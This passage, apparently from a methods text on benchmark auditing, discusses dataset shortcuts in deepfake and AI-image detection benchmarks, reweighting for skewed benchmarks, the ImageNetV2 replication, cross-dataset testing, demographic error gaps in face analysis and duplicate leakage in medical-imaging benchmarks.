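GenImage is the best-known case of a format shortcut. Patrick Grommelt, Janis Keuper and colleagues analysed the problem in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024). According to Keuper and Keuper's summary, the real pictures in existing benchmarks were compressed files of many shapes and sizes, while the fakes were uncompressed squares of a fixed size, and detectors exploited the difference in size. Miyachi and Uys cite the same paper for the conclusion that compression and resolution distort results on GenImage.

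JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail in each, which leaves faint traces in the pixels even after software has opened the file. If every photograph in a benchmark is a JPEG and every fake is a PNG, a format that discards nothing, the rule "JPEG means real" gets a balanced accuracy of 100%. On a social network that converts all uploads to JPEG, the same rule classifies everything as real, so it catches no fakes and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

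In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) applied the third check to three sets of deepfake videos in November 2026. They first scored each video by its file size, treating larger files as more likely to be fake. They then divided the size by the video's length, because longer videos need more storage. Neither score uses the picture or sound.

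| Video set | AUC from file size | AUC from size per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1M-Deepfakes | 70.1% | 91.2% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 66.3% | 85.8% |
| DFDC | 50.0% | – |

A plot of size against length for DFDC showed no clear separation between real and fake videos. The FakeAVCeleb test has only 70 real and 70 fake videos, so its 85.8% result could be off by about 6 points either way, but it is still far above guessing.

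An auditor who tried only a standard classifier on FakeAVCeleb would have missed that size and length help distinguish its real videos from its fake ones. The training set has 430 real videos and 18,018 fake ones, and a standard classifier trained on their size and length got an AUC of 41% on the test set. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight, the same method got 85%.

A classifier that learned the relation between size and length on 1M-Deepfakes also worked on FakeAVCeleb, with an AUC of about 85%. It had no access to the content, and it worked on both datasets because they share the same fault. Success on a second dataset therefore doesn't prove that a detector has learned something general about fakes, though researchers often treat it as proof.

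Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not establish the cause. The fakes in both sets started as existing videos, so the software that altered them may have saved them with different settings. Astrid and Foteinopoulou also leave open whether a detector that sees only the decoded pictures and sound could use the difference. It seems that a detector could do so for still images, because Xu and colleagues found that the numbers a vision model computes from the pixels almost perfectly separate compressed from uncompressed pictures.

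They then measured how much detectors rely on format. They took 150 real and 150 generated pictures from each of 24 image sets and made four versions of every picture: untouched, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format), and a simulation of three rounds of reposting on social media. Pairing each version of the real pictures with each version of the generated ones gives 16 tests with the same content. The "format gap" is the average change in AUC when the real and generated pictures swap versions, for instance from real JPEGs and generated WebPs to the reverse.

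For eight of the ten trained detectors, the gap was between 5.7 and 35.7 points. NPR, which looks at relations between neighbouring pixels, had the largest gap. In its worst pairing its AUC was 13.2%, so it rated the real picture as more likely to be fake about seven times out of eight. A recent detector called CuRe had a gap of only 0.6 points. The researchers were promoting their own detector, which had a gap of 2.5 points, but their test is easy to copy and would suit any benchmark of this kind.

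Converting all the files to one format before the test removes the crudest shortcut for telling real from fake. It doesn't make the two classes equivalent, because an image that was JPEG-compressed before the conversion can keep traces of that compression. It is better to put both classes through the same processing steps from the start.

### Changing the source of the real items

Keuper and Keuper tested six detectors on photographs new to the detectors: 1,000 iPhone pictures from LAION-5B and a few dozen they took themselves with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. The table shows the share each detector correctly classified as real.

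| Detector | Usual benchmark photographs | iPhone pictures from LAION-5B | New iPhone pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Fusing | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| GRAM | 67% | 92% | 87% |
| DCT | 75% | 88% | 50% |
| LGRAD | 74% | 74% | 27% |
| DIRE | 84% (real and fake together) | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six detectors did worse on the new pictures than on the usual ones, while CNNSpot held steady and GRAM improved. DIRE had already failed on every older iPhone picture, so recent phones can't be why it did worse.

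Keuper and Keuper blame the software that modern phones use to enhance pictures. Their test can't isolate that cause, because they saved the new pictures as raw files, without the usual JPEG compression. A detector that had learned to associate uncompressed files with fakes would label them fake even without the enhancement. The best evidence for their explanation is a comparison of the same scenes in good and poor light, since poor light triggers more processing. DCT recognised all the well-lit pictures from the 13 mini but only half of the dark ones, while none of the other detectors did worse in the dark. The percentages suggest that each group held only about ten pictures.

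Wu and colleagues ran a larger version of the check on FairTalking-Bench. They trained an Xception detector on fakes and on real videos from one of the three collections, then tested it with real videos from each of the other two. Accuracy ranged from 97.0% to 98.6% across the six combinations, showing little sign of source bias.

Those are plain accuracies, though, so if the tests kept the benchmark's mix of eight fakes to one real video, a detector could score 97.0% while misclassifying up to 27% of the real videos. The swap also left the fakes unchanged. All the fakes began as Flickr portraits and none of the real videos did, so a detector that recognised something about those portraits would pass with any collection of real videos.

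A second experiment by the same team suggests that this happened. They made fakes from frames of the real videos in one collection, so that each fake showed the same person, with the same voice, as its real counterpart. All four detectors had an AUC of at least 98.0% when distinguishing this collection's real videos from fakes based on Flickr portraits, made with the same audio and generators. With the matched fakes, the AUC fell to between 42% and 55%. The team then filmed 126 volunteers, made fakes of them in the same way, and got AUCs of 38% to 50%.

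Wu and colleagues suspect that the detectors use the person's identity as a shortcut. Nobody appears in both the training and the test data, so the detectors can't have memorised individual faces. They must have learned something that the portraits have in common, perhaps pose or picture quality, and in that case it is a source shortcut. On a standard measure of the distance between sets of videos, matching the people in the real and fake videos cut the difference by almost three quarters in the face region but hardly changed it in the background.

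### Fakes that people have shared

Yu, Zhang and colleagues took the fifth check furthest in *WildAIGC-Bench* (October 2026). They started from news events and online claims instead of generators, and collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated and 638 photographs of similar subjects.

Several language models ran scheduled searches for candidate images on news, fact-checking and social media sites. One model screened the results and drafted labels, and people then checked each label against evidence about that image. They accepted a creator's own disclosure, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible mark from the generator, or a fact-checker's published finding. They dropped images with weak evidence. The selection process used no detector, so the benchmark avoids the problem with failure screens.

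Checking each image matters because a false story can use a genuine picture. People often share a real photograph with the wrong date or place, and a fact-checking article may print the genuine original beside the fake. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that went through 3,841 fact-checking articles and labelled 2,884 images as AI-generated with no human review. When the researchers checked 300 of these by hand, about 92% of the labels were right. The errors were mostly images on which the fact-checker had reached no verdict and genuine photographs reused out of context. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,884 labels would be wrong. This may be tolerable in training data, the set's intended use, but it is a lot for a test.

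Yu and colleagues ran ten visual detectors, specialised programs that classify an image from its pixels, on their benchmark, WildAIGC-Bench, and on eight earlier ones. Each detector had a lower balanced accuracy on WildAIGC-Bench than its average on the earlier benchmarks. The table shows five of the detectors and the best of eight general-purpose AI models, which the researchers tested only on WildAIGC-Bench.

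| Detector | Average on eight earlier benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench | Recall there | False-positive rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| Effort | 58.9% | 53.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained themselves, has the highest average on the eight earlier benchmarks. Its training data included some from WildRF, one of the eight, but this inflates the average only slightly, since PE-518 averages 94.4% on the other seven. On the new benchmark it wrongly flagged 11 of the 638 photographs and missed 463 of the 600 fakes. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the detector's AUC also fell, from 98.6% to 56.6%.

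Most of the losses came from missed fakes. This is what we would expect if the detectors had learned to associate compression with real photographs, because platforms compress fakes too. In the set that Pantsios and colleagues collected, 74% of the images labelled as fake were JPEG files. But circulated fakes also differ from laboratory ones in other ways. Some are small edits to a genuine photograph. In one, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront to suggest that a fire hazard had gone.

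For 20 of the edits, the benchmark also contains the original photograph, so the real and fake items share a scene and, for the most part, a source. Random guessing would classify both pictures correctly in five pairs on average. Gemini classified both correctly in eight pairs, the best result, and PE-518 in none. This is the cleanest comparison in the benchmark, but 20 pairs are too few to rank detectors.

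Even 79.2% is modest if fakes are rare. Suppose one shared picture in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 pictures, a detector with Gemini's rates would flag 60 of the 100 fakes and about 155 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the pictures it flagged would be genuine.

### The same checks on WildAIGC-Bench

The benchmark contains only fakes that someone exposed, because there is no evidence to cite for a fake that nobody questioned. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours traceable cases. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers scores, since exposed fakes may be the clumsier ones, or fact-checkers may pick those that fooled the most people. The evidence for several labels includes SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, so images from generators that add such a mark may be easier to confirm and therefore overrepresented.

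The two classes come from different places again:

| | Fakes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 638 |
| Web pages | 487 | 89 |
| Websites | 162 | 34 |
| Largest website | Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, with 131 | Australia's public broadcaster, with 201 |
| Share from the five largest websites | 46% | 89% |

Two broadcasters supplied 378 of the 638 photographs. These are largely press pictures with a named photographer or an editorial record, which is good evidence for their labels, but they don't represent the range of pictures people post. The false-positive rates were therefore measured mostly on press photographs, and Keuper and Keuper's small test suggests that they could be much higher on phone snapshots.

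To see whether a few pages dominated the scores, Yu and colleagues recalculated them with one vote per web page. Gemini's score dropped from 79.2% to 76.6%, but it still ranked first. This method keeps a single page with many images from dominating the scores, but the fact-checking site with 131 images may have spread them over many pages, so one vote per website would be a stricter test.

The paper also compares the topics of the two classes. Public affairs and conflict form the largest group in both. Commerce and everyday life make up 17.0% of the fakes and 11.1% of the photographs, while sport makes up 8.2% and 14.9%. These differences are moderate. The paper reports no such comparison for file format, size or age, and no classifier trained on those features, so the second and third checks remain largely undone.

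Some images came as screenshots of posts, with a caption or parts of the app around the picture, and the researchers provide cropped versions of these. The published counts show that all 126 are fakes, since none of the photographs needed a crop, and this gives detectors a shortcut. On the uncropped files, labeling every such screenshot fake would catch 21% of the fakes with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 60.5%. That matches the balanced accuracy of PE-518 and is higher than that of six of the ten visual detectors.

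The main results rightly use the cropped pictures. Cropping also showed how much the general-purpose models had relied on the surroundings. Their average recall fell by 12.8 points across the 126 images. It fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the claim, but rose by about one point in the 35 cases where the crop removed neither.

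These models can also use information from the news. Kimi, a Chinese model, judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires. This is useful to users, but Yu and colleagues warn that a model's training data may have included the image itself or an article exposing it. The model would not have that help with a new fake.

The ten visual detectors scored so badly that source differences in this benchmark didn't help them much, so their low scores are still valid. But future detectors trained on data collected in the same way could score very well just by learning how fact-checking sites and broadcasters process their images. Anyone with the released files can test in advance how well a rule based on that processing would score.

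### When phones compute their pictures

All these checks assume that "real" has a clear meaning, but Keuper and Keuper doubt that it still does. They cite a figure that phones take more than 90% of all photographs. A phone may merge several exposures, combine the views of two lenses or brighten a dark scene with a neural network. The phone does much of this by default, and the owner can't always switch it off. Keuper and Keuper expect this processing to become more like the generators that make fakes as phones get faster.

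In WildAIGC-Bench, the instructions that Yu and colleagues gave the general-purpose models count AI "enhancement" as fake but exempt ordinary cropping, compression and colour adjustment. One image in the benchmark is an AI reconstruction of blurry footage that added clear facial details that were not in the recording, and 23 of the 24 models and detectors classified it as real. Few people would object to labelling that image fake. But a night photograph that a phone has sharpened with a neural network is also enhanced, and the instructions don't distinguish the two cases.

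Keuper and Keuper suggest defining a fake as a picture that somebody altered with harmful intent. They concede that intent is hard to infer from an image and that the same change can be harmless in one picture and deceptive in another. The definition would also exclude images that belong in any test of AI detection, such as a fashion campaign in WildAIGC-Bench that the clothing company Mango declared to be AI-generated. They acknowledge that no consistent definition may exist, and that watermarks or digital signatures, which record a picture's origin, might serve people better than detectors.

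A benchmark builder does not need a general definition of "real". The label could mean the file as the camera saved it, with nothing generated afterwards, and pictures that the phone heavily enhanced could form a separate domain with its own false-positive rate. Records can confirm or refute such a label. The photographs in WildAIGC-Bench would need more evidence to meet this definition, because a credit line shows who took a picture but not what the camera's software did to it.

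## Estimating how far the skew moves scores and correcting for it

An auditor who finds the wrong proportions in a benchmark can often correct the score by reweighting, without changing the items. The firm in the first section had questions that were 20% programming, 40% law and 40% management, and reweighting to match them lowered model A's score from 82% to 58% and model B's from 78% to 72%. That calculation treated the accuracy in each domain as known. In practice the firm has to estimate it from the benchmark's items, and there may be very few in the domains that matter most.

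### What reweighting costs

Suppose the benchmark has 500 items, with 400 on programming and 50 each on law and management. To match the firm's proportions, we weight each programming item by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each law or management item by 0.4/0.1 = 4. One law question then counts as much as 16 programming questions, so a lucky guess on it distorts the score 16 times as much as a lucky guess on a programming question.

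Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of evenly weighted items that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

Here v_i is the weight of item i. The firm's weights add up to 500 and their squares to 400 × 0.0625 + 100 × 16 = 1,625, so n_eff is 500²/1,625, and the 500 items give the precision of about 154. An auditor who knows only the shares can get the same figure from n / Σ (p_d² / w_d), where p_d is a domain's true share and w_d its share of the benchmark.

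That formula assumes that answers vary about equally in every domain. If the accuracy a_d and the number of items n_d in each domain are available, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ p_d² × a_d(1 − a_d) / n_d )

The table gives 95% intervals for the two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (400 items) | 90% ± 3 | 80% ± 4 |
| Law (50 items) | 50% ± 14 | 70% ± 13 |
| Management (50 items) | 50% ± 14 | 70% ± 13 |
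| Benchmark's mixture | 82% ± 3 | 78% ± 4 |
| Firm's mixture | 58% ± 8 | 72% ± 7 |

Model B leads by 14 points on the firm's mixture, with an interval of about 3 to 25 points. The firm can be fairly confident that B is the better choice, but it has little idea how much better.

If the firm can afford more items, it should add them in the domains with large weights. Adding 100 law items and 100 management items would cut the standard error of A's reweighted score from 4.0 to 2.3 points. The same reduction would take nearly 1,000 new items if they were added in the old proportions.

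Some survey statisticians cap large weights to limit noise. If the firm capped them at 2, each domain would count for a third of the score. The standard error of A's score would fall by 0.6 points to 3.4, but the cap would add about 5 points of bias by raising the expected score from 58% to 63%.

For a domain with no items, the auditor can still put limits on the score. Suppose 10% of the firm's questions are about medicine and the rest keep their proportions. A's score on all the questions is then 0.9 × 58% plus a tenth of its unknown accuracy in medicine, which puts it between 52% and 62%. The range for B is 65% to 75%. Leaving random error aside, B would score higher even if A answered every medical question correctly and B answered none. This holds until medicine reaches about 12% of the questions, so an auditor can sometimes show that a gap in coverage would not change a particular decision.

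Reweighting also corrects only for recorded properties, and it gives wrong results if the records are noisy. One careful attempt to rebuild a benchmark ran into this problem.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Instead of using weights, a tester can repeat the original data collection and compare scores on the old and new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet's validation set and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores had become specific to those images.

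To build ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet set, the researchers searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 candidates with the definition of a category and selected the pictures that fitted. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its "selection frequency". The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. They then chose ten new pictures per category, with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed wrong labels by hand.

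Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images. Recht and colleagues report drops of 11 to 14 points, although the eight models in their main table lost between 10.3 and 12.5 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random error can't explain drops this large, because the confidence interval for 10,000 images is at most about 1 point either way.

Overuse of the old images doesn't explain it well either. Newer models had more chance to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. The new accuracy followed the old one closely:

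new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

They also assembled two other versions from the same pool of candidates. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| Pictures chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
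|---|---|---|
| Ten with the same spread of frequencies as the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Ten that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them, depending on how strictly the workers' votes filtered the pictures. The first row is puzzling because workers selected those pictures about as often as the originals, so they should have been about equally hard for models.

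*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the gap to the matching. It uses the analogy of a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. To find fair coins that "match" the rigged ones, somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will pass. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

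Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. Most Flickr candidates had not been through ImageNet's filter, so their true frequencies were lower on average. A candidate with a measured frequency of 75% is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same measurement to have a true frequency of, say, 65%. In the simplest model that Engstrom and colleagues give, matching with n workers per picture produces a set in which a fraction n/(n + k) has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. The constant k is larger when the pool's true frequencies are less spread out. With k = 4, the value in their illustration, the share that looks like the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

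They tested the explanation by showing each image in both sets to 40 workers. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, so the new images were less typical. When they repeated the matching with five workers' votes instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

They then estimated what the drop would have been with correct matching. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the original's frequencies, using the 40 votes, reduced it from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But even 40 votes are noisy, so this estimate has a weaker form of the same bias. The jackknife, a standard correction for such bias, gave 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, with an interval of 1.5 points either way. People quote the last figure, which depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but by all three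 estimates at least half of the drop came from the matching.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used existing relabellings of ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have several correct labels, compared with 16% for ImageNet. Ordinary scoring accepts only the one recorded label, so a model that names another object in the picture is marked wrong. Across 315 models, scores fell from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 by roughly 6 to 14 points when only the recorded label counted, 0 to 11 points when any correct label counted, and 0 to 6 points on a measure of how many of a picture's labels the model finds.

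Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely an artefact of single-label scoring, but the two relabellings came from different teams with different rules. Volkov and colleagues found several classes in 33.3% of the ImageNet pictures, twice the share in the labels that Anzaku and colleagues used. When a single team earlier checked 1,000 pictures from each set, it found several classes in 30.0% of the ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 pictures. If the ImageNetV2 annotators looked harder for additional classes, models would get more credit on the new pictures, and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. The third measure also gives equal weight to each group of pictures with the same number of labels, so the 161 ImageNet pictures with five labels count as much in total as the 39,394 with one. By the formula for effective sample size, this weighting gives 46,837 pictures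 the precision of about 2,200 at best.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are also wrong, despite the manual review. They compared the old and new sets by how often two strong models agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate assumes that the models behave the same way on both sets. Guo found that 36 recent models averaged 79% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, so a gap of about 7 points remains for newer systems.

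A score drop on a fresh sample therefore reflects both the original's skew and any skew the remake introduced. The remake's builders can check for added skew by splitting the workers' votes, matching on one half and measuring the result with the other. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original votes, the half used for matching overstated the true selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

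### Training on one dataset and testing on another

An auditor can often skip collecting new data because other datasets for the same task already exist. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a standard car classifier on each of six image datasets and tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The mean score was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

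| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the five others | Tested on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 19.5 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |

Comparing scores along a row can mislead, because some datasets are easier than others. The ImageNet classifier scored 40% lower on other datasets, but it did as well on PASCAL's cars as the classifier trained on PASCAL. Much of the drop must therefore come from ImageNet's cars being easier, rather than from the classifier having learned patterns specific to ImageNet. The last column avoids this problem by keeping the test pictures the same. There the Caltech-101 classifier, nearly perfect on its own dataset, scored little more than half as well as the other two.

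Torralba and Efros attribute the differences to how builders find pictures, how photographers frame objects and where labellers draw the line between categories. They also point to a less familiar cause, the pictures that don't contain the object. A benchmark for finding cars needs examples of "not a car", and each dataset provides only its own kind. When the researchers kept each dataset's cars but took the other pictures from all six datasets, detection scores fell by about 20% on three popular ones. An auditor can easily repeat this test on any benchmark for detecting whether something is present, including the deepfake benchmarks in the last section, where changing the source of the real items was enough to change the scores.

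The same paper introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". A classifier trained on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets correctly identified which dataset a new picture came from 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When the pictures showed only cropped cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars most recognisable as ImageNet's were racing cars, and those most recognisable as Caltech's were seen from the side.

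Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming a picture's source dataset with modern networks and three large web collections: Flickr photographs, captioned web images and pictures from Common Crawl. One network named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing, and a tiny network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. As a control, they divided a single collection at random into pretend datasets, and the networks could no longer find a pattern that carried over to new pictures. Anyone who runs the game should include this control because it shows what score to expect when two sets come from the same source.

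Liu and He believe that the networks rely partly on what the pictures show. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that they rely mostly on the pictures' original size. The typical size differs between the three collections, and resizing a picture to the network's input size leaves traces. When given 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the Common Crawl set, the trained networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that set. Resizing every picture twice, to blur the traces, reduced one network's accuracy from 84% to 71%.

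To measure the content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou turned each picture into numbers with DINOv2, a vision model trained to ignore changes of size and colour, and had an algorithm sort the pictures into three groups without using their sources. The groups matched the sources for 47% of the pictures, against 33% by chance. This probably doesn't prove, as they claim, that the collections differ little in content. A sorting algorithm finds the most obvious groups, such as animals and landscapes, and two collections could have very different shares of animals without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 numbers identified the source 67% of the time, though it may have used traces of size.

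The pattern seems similar in medicine. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that networks can tell which dataset a chest X-ray came from, mainly from pixel brightness and texture rather than anatomy. Guessing the source dataset is therefore a quick way to detect that two datasets differ, but only accuracy on the other dataset shows whether the difference affects the score.

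### Scores for each group

A benchmark with too few examples from a group can hide errors on that group even if every measurement is correct. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the coverage of existing face benchmarks using a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a benchmark released by NIST, and 86.2% of Adience, another popular set. They then built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The table shows error rates on the new set for two of the companies.

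| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of the new set | Microsoft's errors | IBM's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Everyone in the new set | – | – | 6.3% | 12.1% |

With the same error rates but IJB-A's proportions, the overall figures would have been 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM. Reweighting IJB-A alone would not have uncovered the problem either, because only about 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. An error rate of 34.7% among them would have had a margin of error of about 20 points. The new set had about 270 darker-skinned women, which reduced the margin to 6 points. It was still limited, because its portraits were well lit and posed and everyone in it held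 the same job.

Official tests have since found large gaps in face recognition too, where algorithms judge whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the mix of training data matters.

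In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on the face search that police use with a national database. At one setting, searches wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, a difference that an audit by ethnicity alone would have missed.

Scores by group need a suitable measure as well as enough items. *Datasets* describes the Adult dataset, built from the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000. A standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. These higher figures don't show that the model works best for the groups that usually fare worst. Almost all the Black people and women in the data earned less than the cutoff, so a program that always answered "less"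 would also score well on them. Balanced accuracy, or separate error rates for high and low earners in each group, would reveal this problem.

### Duplicates that left the score unchanged

It is easy to mistake an unchanged score after removing faulty items for good news. ImageNet-Hard, whose best score barely moved after Guo corrected the labels, was one example, and brain scans provide another.

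Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited public collections of brain scans used to test tumour classifiers, where published accuracies above 98% are common. They shrank each scan to 64 by 64 pixels and compared every test scan with every training scan by correlation. In the most popular collection, 460 of the 1,600 test scans (28.8%) were nearly identical to a training scan. They had first tried a standard image fingerprint, but it flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray set that contains no duplicates, because X-rays of the same body part look alike. Because a detector can fail this way, an auditor should always try it on a clean set first.

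They then trained nine kinds of network on the original training data and scored them with and without the 460 duplicated scans. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.9 points higher without the duplicates, and the best network scored 95.0% both times. Vangala and colleagues warn that people routinely read this kind of result as a sign that the benchmark is sound.

The arithmetic shows why it isn't. If r is the share of items with a twin in the training data, then for ordinary accuracy

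score with duplicates − score without = r × (accuracy on duplicates − accuracy on the rest)

With r at 28.8%, a change of −0.9 points means that the networks did about 3 points worse on the duplicates than on the other scans. The comparison therefore depends on the other scans being a fair test, and they were not:

- **Shared patients.** One of the collection's sources contains 3,064 images from only 233 patients. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test scans to that source, and for 95.5% of them the training data held another scan of the same patient. Two neighbouring slices of one tumour are different files, so a search for duplicates misses them.
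- **Shared sources.** The scans without tumours came from a different source than most of the scans with tumours. A simple classifier that saw only the image size, file size, compression settings and similar file details separated the two classes with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Two widely used networks that saw the scans themselves scored 96.5% and 96.7%, and the best scored 98.9%.

The 95.9% shows that the benchmark can't distinguish a network that recognises tumours from one that recognises where a scan came from, perhaps by its brightness or the traces of resizing. Removing duplicates fixes neither problem. The figure doesn't prove that the networks relied on the source, because they never saw the file details.

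The comparison also doesn't show whether the networks memorised the duplicates. If those scans were harder than the rest, memorisation might have made up the difference and left the score unchanged. To check whether they were harder, the researchers tested two general models that had never trained on the collection. One scored 3.5 points higher on the duplicates than on the other scans and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the researchers report that the check failed. A better test would be to retrain the networks without the twins and score them on the same 460 scans.

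Confirming results on a second collection doesn't help much here, because 82.9% of the usual second collection is also in the first. Removing the overlap left 559 scans. On these, the networks scored 3.0 points lower on average than on the original test, though three scored higher. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining scans may still come from the same patients or hospitals, and some have doubtful labels.

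Duplicates inflate scores elsewhere. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers seven datasets used to classify malware families from images generated from their code. Removing duplicates lowered the average score across families by 15.1 points on one dataset and by 4.3 to 13.4 points on four others. The change on the remaining two was within the noise. To account for the difference in difficulty, the study also reweights the duplicates and the other test items to the same mixture of families before comparing them. A large drop after removing duplicates is strong evidence of a fault, but the absence of a drop does little to rule out shared patients or sources.

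### What to publish, and what EU law requires

Vangala and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact list of files in each split, the duplicate check and its threshold, and the score of a classifier that sees only file details. They consider the classifier score the most useful of the three. Computing it takes minutes and no special hardware, and it would have exposed the problem with the brain scans at once.

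For other kinds of skew, the most useful thing a benchmark's builders can publish is a table like the firm's, with the number of items, accuracy and interval for each domain. Readers can then weight the domains by their own proportions, which the builders can't know. If the builders also release each model's answer to every item, readers can regroup the items into domains the builders never thought of. A single "representative" score is also useful if the builders state the reference population and the effective sample size beside it.

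Corrected labels should appear beside the originals, with scores for both. Volkov and colleagues do this for ImageNet, leaving out the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from its categories.

| Model | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The correction moves SigLIP 2 ahead of DINOv3, a smaller change than Llama's jump from 16th place to first on MMLU's virology questions. It also raises GPT-5.4's score by 5 points, which a reader who saw only the corrected scores might mistake for an improvement in the model since an earlier test. The corrected scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any of several labels for a third of the pictures. Models trained on ImageNet's original labels gained the least, probably because they had learned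 the old mistakes. On the single-object pictures whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 matched the corrected label 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46% of the time, although EVA-02 is far ahead overall.

Builders should also publish a collection record with the sources, counts and labelling instructions. Without one, auditors have to piece these details together, as they had to for MNIST. Builders can keep this record with almost no effort while they are building the dataset.

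Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. It covers test data as well as training data. Test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on and, where the purpose requires it, reflect the place and setting of use. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people, identify gaps, and keep track of how they collected and labelled the data. They can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so a skewed public benchmark is acceptable if other test data fill its gaps.

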